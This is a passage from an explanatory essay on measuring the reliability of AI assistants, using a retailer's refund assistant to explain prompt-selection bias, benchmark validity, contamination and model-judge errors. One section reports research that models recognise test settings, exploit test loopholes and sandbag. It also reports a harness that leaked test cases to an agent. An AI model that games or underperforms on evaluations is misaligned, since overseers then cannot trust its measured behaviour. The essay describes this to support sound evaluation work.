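The mixed models also showed patterns that an average does not. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the language models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about small tables and another on whether logical arguments were valid. Compared with the logic task, the models' performance on the table problems was more consistent when the same question was repeated, but varied more from one question to the next. This matters to the retailer because a rule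 could send the problem requests to a person if the assistant always failed the same 5%, but not if it had a 5% chance of failing on any request.

Generalised accuracy still covers only questions like those in the test. If the test set contains no requests from customers who bought through another website, a mixed model cannot estimate the system's accuracy on such requests.

### Choosing the best of twenty prompts

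The intervals so far assume that the team chose its version of the system before looking at the scores. But teams often write many versions of the instructions, run them all on the test set, keep the one with the highest score and report that score.

Suppose a team writes 20 versions that are in fact equally good, each with a true pass rate of 93%. On 500 cases, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.14 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The expected score of the winner is therefore

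93% + 1.87 × 1.14 points ≈ 95.1%

The team would report 95% and plan for 5,000 failures a month, but get 7,000. With only 100 test cases, the reported score would be more than four percentage points too high.

This estimate rests on two assumptions that probably exaggerate the problem. The first is that the 20 scores are independent. All the versions run on the same cases, though, so an easy set raises every score. If the correlation between scores is 0.5, the inflation from choosing the winner falls to about 1.5 points. The second assumption is that no version is better than the others. If some are better, the winner is likely to be one of them, and less of its lead will be due to luck.

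The team can avoid this problem by choosing among the versions on one set of cases, then running only the winner on a second set and reporting that score. A team with 500 cases might use 250 for each purpose. The interval would be wider than with all 500, but the estimate would be unbiased, as long as the team does not pick another winner whenever the second result disappoints.

Overuse of a test is harder to notice when it happens gradually. A team that reads its failed cases every Friday, adjusts the instructions and reruns the test is also choosing among versions, though nobody counts how many. The score rises partly because the assistant improves and partly because the instructions come to fit those 500 cases. This is a good way to develop a product, but after a few months the team needs fresh cases to find out how well the assistant works.

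### Very low failure rates

By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many test cases without a failure. Two papers from 1993 applied this arithmetic to the very low failure rates required of aircraft and other systems on which lives depend. Civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

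Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers who ran 10,000 copies continuously would still wait 114 years, on average, to see a failure.

Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement would not save testers enough time, because they find the easy faults first and each further improvement takes longer than the one before. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

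Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability, and then watches it run for a time t₀ without failure, should give it this probability of surviving a further time t:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. An observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours to be 50% confident of a billion more. The same formula works for cases instead of hours. After 500 clean cases, the retailer's assistant has an even chance of failing somewhere in the next 500, which arrive in under four hours at 100,000 requests a month.

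A stronger claim requires other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini examined the main candidates. One is a good development method, but if a method has succeeded on all ten past projects and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds on the eleventh is only 11/12, or about 92%. Another is a backup system, but engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two programs to find how often both will fail, because inputs that are difficult for one tend to be difficult for the other. Combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude that separate feasible testing from a one-in-a-billion target.

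A refund desk needs far less reliability than this. It also fits an exception that Butler and Finelli allow for systems that receive few inputs in use but can run through test inputs quickly, because the retailer can replay a month of requests in much less than a month. Grading the results is harder to speed up. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, the retailer would need 3 million cases without a failure. If a person took one minute to check each, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years for one full-time employee. Checking that many cases is feasible when a few lines of code can detect the failure, such as a payment larger than the price on the order, but not when the decision needs judgement.

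### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has collected far more evidence from real use than exists for most AI products. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

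This difference is far too large to be chance. The published figures imply about 183 injury crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and random variation in a count of 183 is only about 14 either way. Errors in the comparison are a bigger worry. Waymo adjusts the human figure upwards because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly 74%. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that an outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. In Austin, though, Waymo's rate was higher than the human one, which the overall figure doesn't show.

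Estimates for rarer outcomes are less precise because there are fewer events to count. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, or about 3 crashes instead of 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true average for that distance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure, so the advantage is clear even though its exact size is uncertain.

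Deaths are rarer still. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. This follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. If the fleet's true rate equalled the human one, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo's total has almost reached 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, and the national rate covers motorways and motorcycles as well as city streets. Waymo's September 2026 announcement called the data "unequivocal", which is fair for injuries but premature for deaths, for which Waymo acknowledges it does not yet have enough miles to get a statistically significant result.

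The record also excludes freeways and pools many releases of the driving software, so it describes an average over those releases, not the current one. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by release would leave too few in each part for firm conclusions. Waymo does not use the record to decide whether a new release is safe enough. It makes that decision before release, when the new software has no such record, and bases it on a separate safety case.

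The retailer could build up similar evidence. A year of use produces 1.2 million requests, and if none of them led to an address leak, the rule of three would put the leak rate below 2.5 per million under that year's conditions. But this works only if somebody would have noticed a leak. Regulators require Waymo to report any crash in which an airbag deploys or somebody alleges an injury, whereas a customer who receives a stranger's address may delete the message without reporting it.

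## Do the tests measure what matters in use?

A test score can be very precise and still not measure what matters in use. If the retailer tested its refund assistant on a million stored cases, the score would have almost no sampling error, but it would still reflect only performance on those kinds of case, as marked by the test's rules. Validity is the degree to which a test score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so a test can be valid for one conclusion and not for another. The assistant's 95% score may be good evidence that it can apply the returns policy to a clearly described complaint, but poor evidence that it can run the refund desk.

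### From passing the test to handling refunds

The retailer knows that the assistant passed 475 of 500 test cases and wants to conclude that it handles refunds properly. To conclude this, the retailer has to assume that the cases cover the requests customers send, that the test task matches the job, and that the score corresponds to the outcome the retailer cares about.

Suppose the team took all its cases from orders on its own website, but one in ten real requests comes from someone who bought through an online marketplace. If the assistant passes 95% of the other requests, its overall pass rate could be anywhere from 85.5% (if it fails every marketplace request) to 95.5% (if it passes them all). That range is more than twice as wide as the interval from sampling error, and adding another thousand cases from the website would not narrow it.

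Even with perfect coverage, the test may be easier than the job. In a stored case, the customer typically gives the order number, the problem and the request in one message. Real customers forget the order number, attach a blurred photograph, or mention only in their fourth message that they have thrown the kettle away. The test then measures whether the assistant decides correctly once it has the facts, but not whether it can get them from the customer, which is a large part of the job.

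The answer format also affects test results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared test conditions, including multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and found that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. The gap ran in different directions for safety and for capability, and a result in one format did not predict the size of the gap. So if the retailer tests its model by asking it to choose between "approve" and "refuse", it can't subtract a few points to estimate how the full assistant will do.

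Finally, the marking rule may check the wrong thing. If a case passes whenever the customer receives the right sum, an assistant can pass without verifying the customer's identity. It can also pass after wrongly telling the customer that the policy covers all breakages, which could mislead them when they next make a claim. For this reason, *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) proposes auditing the successes in customer-service tests, with separate checks on what an agent did and what it told the customer about the policy.

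### A review of 445 benchmarks

Psychologists have worried about validity for much longer than software developers, because they cannot measure personality directly to check whether a personality test is right. They say a test has content validity when it covers all the important parts of what it measures, ecological validity when it resembles the real setting, and predictive validity when it forecasts later performance. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used these ideas to review published benchmarks for comparing language models.

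The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, what task it used, how it scored answers and what its makers claimed.

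| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| At least some cases chosen at random | 17.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost every paper had at least one weakness. Of the definitions the papers gave, 47.8% were of disputed concepts, such as "harmlessness". About 12% of benchmarks relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a model's score on them would not predict how well it handles large numbers. The retailer could make the same mistake by testing with the complaints in its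 staff training manual, which somebody chose because they illustrate the rules neatly.

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review covers only published research. Nobody has done a similar review of companies' private test sets, which may be better or worse.

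Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and the first four apply to a refund desk with little change. A team should define what it wants to measure and measure the parts separately, so that "handles refunds properly" becomes a decision on eligibility, an amount, an explanation and the protection of customer data. It should keep unrelated skills out of the score. If a misplaced bracket in a tool request fails a case, the test partly measures formatting, and the team should allow a retry or measure formatting separately. The cases should represent the whole range of the task, which a small, carefully chosen set can do better than a large one chosen for convenience. A team that reuses old data should record its source and weaknesses. The other four recommendations concern contamination, statistical comparison, error analysis, and an explicit argument for the test's validity.

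The review judges benchmarks by how their makers built them. Kearns (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, instead tries to assess validity from the scores. If several tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others. But larger models tend to do better on everything, so a statistical analysis can easily mistake size for an ability such as mathematical reasoning.

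Kearns's model therefore has three levels. A language model's size helps predict its abilities, which predict its scores, and each score also contains measurement error. When Kearns fitted the three-level model to results from a public leaderboard of open models, it explained the scores better than a standard method from psychology that leaves out size. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than a method from computer science that leaves out measurement error.

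This is an advance for comparing models, but a company can't do much with it yet. The method needs the scores of many models on many tests, but the retailer has only one assistant and one test. It also predicts benchmark scores from other benchmark scores. Scores on a group of tests could agree closely even if all the tests miss the same feature of real use, such as customers who leave out important details.

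### Errors in an airline test

τ-bench is a public test that closely resembles the retailer's problem. An agent talks to a simulated customer, whose part a language model plays, follows a written policy and changes records through tools. The test compares the final state of the database with the expected one. Its airline part has 50 tasks, which include bookings, cancellations and refunds, and AI developers have widely used it to measure how good their models are as agents.

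Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the tasks by hand in *SABER* and found many mistakes. In one task, a customer complains about a delay but does not want to change or cancel the flight. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy. Another task accepted only one order of steps, although the policy allowed several. In 31 of the 50 tasks, the customer's instructions also lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the test would accept only one of them.

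Cuadron and colleagues estimated that these faults limited scores on the airline tasks to roughly 70%, however good the agent was. They corrected the tasks and ran three models on the original and corrected versions, averaging three runs.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

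GPT-5 moved from last to first among the three models after the test's answers and instructions were revised. An airline that chose its model from the original scores might have picked either of the other two, although a six-point spread on only 50 tasks was not strong evidence that any model was better. The improvement came partly from corrected answers and partly from clearer instructions, which made the tasks easier.

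Evaluators can also drop the faulty tasks instead of repairing them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) excluded the 24 of 50 tasks in which the audit had found errors and used only the other 26. Accuracy rose for every agent. The agents' estimates of their own accuracy also looked better, because the test no longer marked an agent as overconfident when it was right and the answer key was wrong.

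The same researchers publish detailed results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). On Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page, the agent scores 51.6% on all 50 tasks and 67.7% on the 26 clean ones. If both figures come from the same runs, the agent passed only about 34% of the time on the 24 faulty tasks. Some of this gap may exist because the faulty tasks were also harder, since complicated tasks give the person writing the answer key more chances to make mistakes. With only 26 tasks, the margin of error on the clean score could be as much as 18 points either way.

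Test errors can also make a system look better than it is. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing would score 38% on the airline tasks. Many of those tasks require the agent to refuse a request, so the database should stay unchanged, and the test often didn't check whether the customer received a reply. Of the 13 agents listed on Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original tasks, four scored below 38% and the best scored 58.8%. The best score Princeton HAL lists for the clean tasks is 83.1%.

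The retailer could easily build the same flaw into its own test. If 40% of its cases are requests the assistant should refuse, and the test only checks that no money moved, an assistant that crashes on start-up will score 40%.

*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, fixed both kinds of fault and found that they had made the gap between strong and weak models look smaller than it was. Strong models scored higher on the repaired tasks. Some small models scored much lower once empty replies counted as failures, and one of them had ended half of its airline trials with an empty reply.

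Newer tests have had similar problems. *SENTINEL* (2026) checked 2,572 failed runs on a banking test from the same family and found tasks that no correct agent could pass, because the expected answer depended on something the policy left open or contradicted. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that experts also had to correct the answers in tests of turning questions into database queries before they could compare agents fairly.

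A team can find many such errors by reading the transcripts of its failed runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a procedure for τ-bench in which a language model receives the transcript of a failed run, the policy and the answer key. The model first checks whether the agent broke an explicit rule. If not, it checks whether the agent reasonably did what the customer asked, and only then looks for a fault in the test. One person could check the retailer's 25 failures this way in an afternoon, even without a model's help.

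However, somebody who reads only the failures can only push the score up. Wrong answers in the key also let bad decisions pass. Suppose that 5% of the retailer's answers say "approve" where they should say "refuse", or the reverse. An assistant that decides correctly with probability p, whatever the state of the key, would then score

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)

A perfect assistant would score 95%, and one that is right 95% of the time would score 90.5%. The retailer's assistant scored 95%, so it could be flawless, or it could make the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key, which is quite likely if both learned from the same past decisions. To find out which, the team also needs to check a sample of the answers that passed.

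### What happened when people used the tools

Even a test with perfect answers can miss problems that arise when people use a system. The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial at Oxford, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any source they liked.

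When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The models had the knowledge, but it was lost in conversation with users, who often left out important details and did not always recognise the right suggestion when a model made it. The trial also used language models to simulate patients, but these simulations did not predict the failures that real people had. This casts doubt on τ-bench and other tests that use a simulated customer.

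The trial's participants were imagining an illness, and a person with real chest pain may describe it more carefully. Developers have since replaced all three models, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, so the percentages are probably out of date. But the reason for the gap is not specific to those models. Testing any assistant on complete, well-written cases leaves out the step where these users failed.

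Models that did well on medical exam questions went on to name the right conditions from written descriptions. A hospital that wanted software to suggest diagnoses from a doctor's notes would therefore have learned something useful from the exam scores. But the scores did not predict how well the models would work when the person typing knew no medicine.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which answer questions by retrieving documents from the companies' own legal databases. The Stanford-led team asked just over 200 legal questions and reviewed the responses by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated more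 often, so retrieval helped.

LexisNexis had advertised linked citations free of hallucinations. A link can lead to a real case even when the tool misstates what the court decided, so it could pass a test of its links and still misinform the lawyer. The measured rates do not represent ordinary use in a law firm, because the researchers chose some questions to be difficult, including ones with a false premise, and the suppliers have since changed the models behind the tools.

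These studies fit a wider pattern that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world. Bengio and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. First, many benchmarks do not accurately measure the ability they are meant to measure. For example, a multiple-choice format may let a model find the answer by a shortcut. Second, benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use, which also depends on the users and the consequences. Third, tests before release cannot cover every way a system may fail.

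For the second reason, they cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Making a refund assistant friendlier may similarly make it more inclined to agree with a customer who is wrong about the policy, and a test made up of polite, accurate complaints would not reveal the change.

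Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in some of the more than 300,000 real interactions studied. This finding doesn't show how well the benchmark scores predicted the frequency of unsafe answers.

Their third reason applies to some applications more than others. They write mainly about general-purpose AI and severe risks, where an attacker may get round a safeguard by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A refund desk receives a narrower range of requests and can pass unusual ones to a person. The gap should be smaller for a narrow application, but nobody can assume it is small without checking.

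### Cases the system has already seen

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test cases. The model may then reproduce the answers from memory, so its score is weak evidence of how it will handle new cases. Kearns notes that models can also make mistakes when somebody rephrases a question or changes the names in an arithmetic problem. Such mistakes could mean that the model has partly memorised the originals, or only that it is sensitive to wording.

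Simple arithmetic shows how much contamination can matter. Suppose that the system has seen a share c of the test cases and passes all of those, and that it passes new cases at a rate p. Its score will be

c + (1 − c)p

If a system scores 95% on a test, and a fifth of the cases were in its training data and it passed all of those, its pass rate on new cases is 93.75%. If half were in its training data, the rate is 90%, and the retailer would have twice as many failures as it expected. The share is usually unknown because AI companies say little about their training data.

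A company that writes its own test cases and keeps them private avoids most of this. But answers can also reach a system through other parts of the application, even if the model was never trained on them. In December 2025, Princeton HAL announced on its *TAU-bench Airline* page the removal of all results for one type of agent, because the agent's harness gave the model a file of worked examples that included cases from the test.

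The retailer could make this mistake without noticing if it builds its test from last year's tickets and also lets the assistant search past tickets for similar complaints. When the test presents the cracked kettle, the search may return that same ticket, including the staff member's decision. The assistant will then score well on the test but do worse for next month's customers, whose tickets nobody has resolved yet. To prevent this, the team has to remove the test tickets from the search collection and from any examples in the instructions.

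### Systems that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. In experiments, some models have also done worse under evaluation than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. A dangerous ability could therefore go undetected before release.

A model can behave differently in tests without anything like a human motive, because its output depends on its input and test inputs often look different from real ones. A test customer may be called "Jane Doe", with order number 12345 and a payment tool that returns "mock refund successful". If the training data contained many tests, the model may have learned to respond differently to such details. It might follow the policy more strictly when they appear, or act more carelessly because nothing seems to depend on the result.

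Most of this evidence comes from experiments, often designed to bring out the behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues caution that it may not carry over to ordinary use. There is no particular reason to think that a refund assistant holds back on its test cases. Still, the retailer can easily check by running the same cases twice, once with the obvious placeholders and once with realistic names, dates and tool responses. If the scores differ, the realistic version is the one to trust. If they agree, the model may still be recognising the test from a detail that the team did not change.

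### Testing on the company's own traffic

Many developers would answer, largely correctly, that these are mostly problems with public benchmarks, and that test cases sampled from a company's own customers' requests have the right mix of products and complaints, contain real spelling mistakes, and have not been used to train any AI company's models. For the retailer, a random sample of last month's requests would include the marketplace customers and look much less like a test. Using such a sample would improve the validity of the retailer's test more than any other single change.

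Logs would not show how customers would converse with the new version, however, because they record only what customers said to the staff or to the earlier version of the assistant. If the new version asks a different question, such as "Do you still have the kettle?", the log contains no answer. The team can test only the first reply, or let a language model play the customer for the rest of the conversation. That kind of simulation failed to predict the results of the Oxford trial.

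Past traffic also reflects the old service. If customers used to wait forty minutes on the telephone, those with small claims gave up and left no record. When an assistant replies in seconds, they will submit those claims, and so will people who would never have made a doubtful claim to a human. Any sample of past requests will underrepresent both groups.

Real traffic also doesn't come with correct answers. Testers can use what the staff decided at the time, but staff make mistakes and may disagree about the parcel in the rain. If they wrongly refused such claims for years, an assistant that refuses them too will pass. An expert can decide the cases again, but this is slow, and the record may omit what the customer said on the telephone. Even then, the score covers only the decision, not its consequences. In the records, a customer who accepted a wrong refusal and took their business elsewhere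 looks the same as one who accepted a correct refusal.

The most direct check on validity is whether the test has predicted live results before. For each release, the retailer can compare the test score with the share of correct decisions in an expert review of live requests. This can take many releases. Suppose the releases' true pass rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and each release is tested on a fresh sample of 500 cases, which adds sampling error with a standard deviation of about one point. Even if the test is perfectly valid and the review has no error, the expected correlation between test scores and live results is only about 0.7. With eight releases, an observed correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly zero to 0.94.

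Comparing types of request is quicker than comparing releases, because request types usually differ more. If the assistant passes 99% of the test cases about late parcels and 80% of those about damaged goods, the live review should show a gap of similar size. If late parcels instead cause most of the wrong decisions in the review, the team knows that its test cases on late parcels are missing something and which conversations to read first.

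## Can the grading be trusted?

The retailer's score of 95% also depends on the grading. If the grader marked wrong decisions as correct, the assistant made more than the 25 mistakes the test found, however well the team chose its cases.

Code can check whether the assistant paid the right sum. But a refusal can be worded in many acceptable ways, so a person or a language model has to read the reply to grade it.

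| Grader | Time and cost for 500 replies | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Seconds, almost free | Rejects a good answer in an unexpected form |
| Expert | About 42 hours, at five minutes each | Slips, and disagrees with other experts |
| Model judge | Minutes, a few dollars | Repeats the same mistake on every similar reply |

The estimate of the judge's cost is based on 2,000 tokens per case, or a million in all. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges, with list prices between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens.

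### Setting up a judge

The team first writes a marking guide that splits "a good reply" into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the reply give the correct reason for refusing?" For each question, the judge receives the customer's message, the assistant's reply, the relevant policy and the order record, and returns a verdict with a reason. Experts grade a sample of the same replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team then counts the good replies that the judge failed and the bad ones it passed, reads the disagreements, and rewrites any question that proves vague. Finally, the team tests the judge again on expert-graded replies that were not used to rewrite the questions.

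*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked its judge in much this way. Practising attorneys wrote the questions, model answers and marking criteria, spending about four hours on each question. Three attorneys and three candidate judges then marked 341 criteria across 45 answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict on 87.4% of the criteria. It wrongly passed 5.6% and wrongly failed 7.0%, and the researchers chose it partly because these errors nearly balanced. But the attorneys had failed only about a third of the criteria, and GPT-5.4 wrongly passed about 17% of those.

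The judge agreed with the majority of three attorneys more often than pairs of attorneys agreed with each other (83.4% of the criteria), but this comparison favors the judge. A majority is easier to agree with than an individual because it outvotes one attorney's mistake. The same figures imply that the average attorney agreed with the majority about 92% of the time, partly because each attorney's own vote counted toward it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that pooling human labels in this way often makes judges appear to match or surpass people.

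### High agreement is easy when most answers are good

If 95% of an assistant's replies are good, a judge that passes every reply will agree with the experts 95% of the time. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge checked whether each of 105 responses contained a faithful description. It passed all 105, so it matched the researchers' labels on 102 but missed all three inaccurate responses.

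Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that passes everything. On a benchmark of people's preferences between two chatbot replies, Norman and colleagues found that judges that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. The correction for chance explains only part of that gap, because the 85% leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.

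Kappa also changes with the mix of good and bad answers. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) therefore recommends measures built from the true-pass rate, which is the share of good answers the judge passes, and the false-pass rate, which is the share of bad answers it passes. Youden's J, the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers at the same rate.

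### From the judge's score to the true pass rate

Suppose a model judge graded the retailer's 500 cases, and that it passes 99% of good replies and 60% of bad ones. Its observed pass rate is then a mixture:

observed rate = true pass rate × 0.99 + (1 − true pass rate) × 0.60

Solving for the true pass rate gives a general correction:

true pass rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

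If the judge passes 99% of good replies and 60% of bad ones, an observed pass rate of 95% implies a true rate of (0.95 − 0.60) / (0.99 − 0.60), or about 89.7%. About 51 of the 500 replies are therefore wrong, not 25, and at 100,000 requests a month the retailer should expect about 10,300 failures instead of 5,000. The judge passed about 444 of the 449 good replies and 31 of the 51 bad ones, for a total of 475. A team that reads only the 25 failed cases will find about 20 of the mistakes and miss the other 31.

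This judge would still agree with experts on 93% of the cases, but it would shrink every difference in pass rate to 39% of its real size. If a new version's true pass rate fell by three points, its measured pass rate would fall by only 1.2 points.

### How much do people still have to label?

The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval. The two error rates come from a calibration sample, a set of replies that both people and the judge have graded. Write p for the observed rate, θ for the corrected one, t and f for the true-pass and false-pass rates, n for the number of test cases, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of good and bad replies in the calibration sample. The variance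 of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + θ²t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (t − f)²

With 500 test cases and a calibration sample of 100 good and 100 bad replies, the retailer's 95% interval runs from roughly 83% to 97%. Dividing by (t − f)² widens the interval, because a judge that barely separates good from bad replies provides little information. Even with unlimited test cases, the margin would be about five points either way.

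The retailer would do better to ignore the judge and have experts grade 200 randomly chosen replies, which would give a margin of error of about four points. When Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies, none of the seven judges they examined gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly. On an easier benchmark, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge did give a more precise estimate. If the retailer's judge passed only 5% of bad replies, each expert label used to calibrate it would be as useful as about six used directly, provided the judge could grade a very large number of cases.

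Collecting the bad replies takes a lot of work too. If one reply in ten is bad, experts must read about 1,000 to find 100. The team could write bad replies itself, but the judge might spot those more easily than the assistant's real mistakes. Some projects use fewer human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 human-labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's classification of 65,704 pairs as similar or not, and included the uncertainty from the small sample in its results.

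A calibration sample can also go out of date. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that one judge had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.09 on another's. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, the corrected scores could rank the weaker model higher with high confidence. The retailer could be misled in the same way if a new version of its assistant writes more persuasive wrong answers. If the false-pass rate rose from 60% to 70% while the assistant's accuracy stayed the same, a correction using the old rates would raise the score from 89.7% to 92.4%.

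### Position, length and family

Some of a judge's errors are predictable. For example, it may favour whichever of two replies comes first. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four older families of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Swapping the order of the replies changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. This bias varies between models. Norman and colleagues found that the first reply's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 points for Qwen 3 8B.

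Qwen 3 8B was also among the most consistent judges when the researchers repeated the same comparisons, so consistent verdicts don't show that a judge is right. Running each comparison in both orders reveals whether a judge favors a reply because of its position, and grading one reply at a time avoids the problem. A preference for longer replies used to be another common worry, but it was negligible in all 21 models, though the researchers tried only one set of instructions.

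Judges also favour models related to them. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, a model's replies received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from other judges. Clear marking criteria don't prevent this. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests, and used tests whose results code could verify. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models, although its verdicts were 97% correct overall. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

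Newer models still have this problem. When *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of laboratory planning, replaced GPT-5.6 Terra with Claude Opus 5 as the grader, scores rose by 5.7 points on average, but Opus 5's own score rose by 10.6. The retailer should choose a judge from a different family than its assistant's model. It should also keep the same judge when it compares versions, because changing the judge can change the scores. On *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of instruction-following, the same saved responses averaged 68.1% when Claude Opus 4.6 graded them and 61.2% when GPT-5.5 did.

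### Judging specialist work

A model acting as a judge may struggle to detect what an answer leaves out. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could detect medical answers that omitted information a patient needed. The measure was AUC, which here is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best judge reached 0.56 on 540 answers that clinicians had checked for omissions, and 0.66 on a larger set.

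Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, so the judges would have saved them almost no work. Even when a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. GPT-5 Mini was the strongest model in the study, and larger models may do better.

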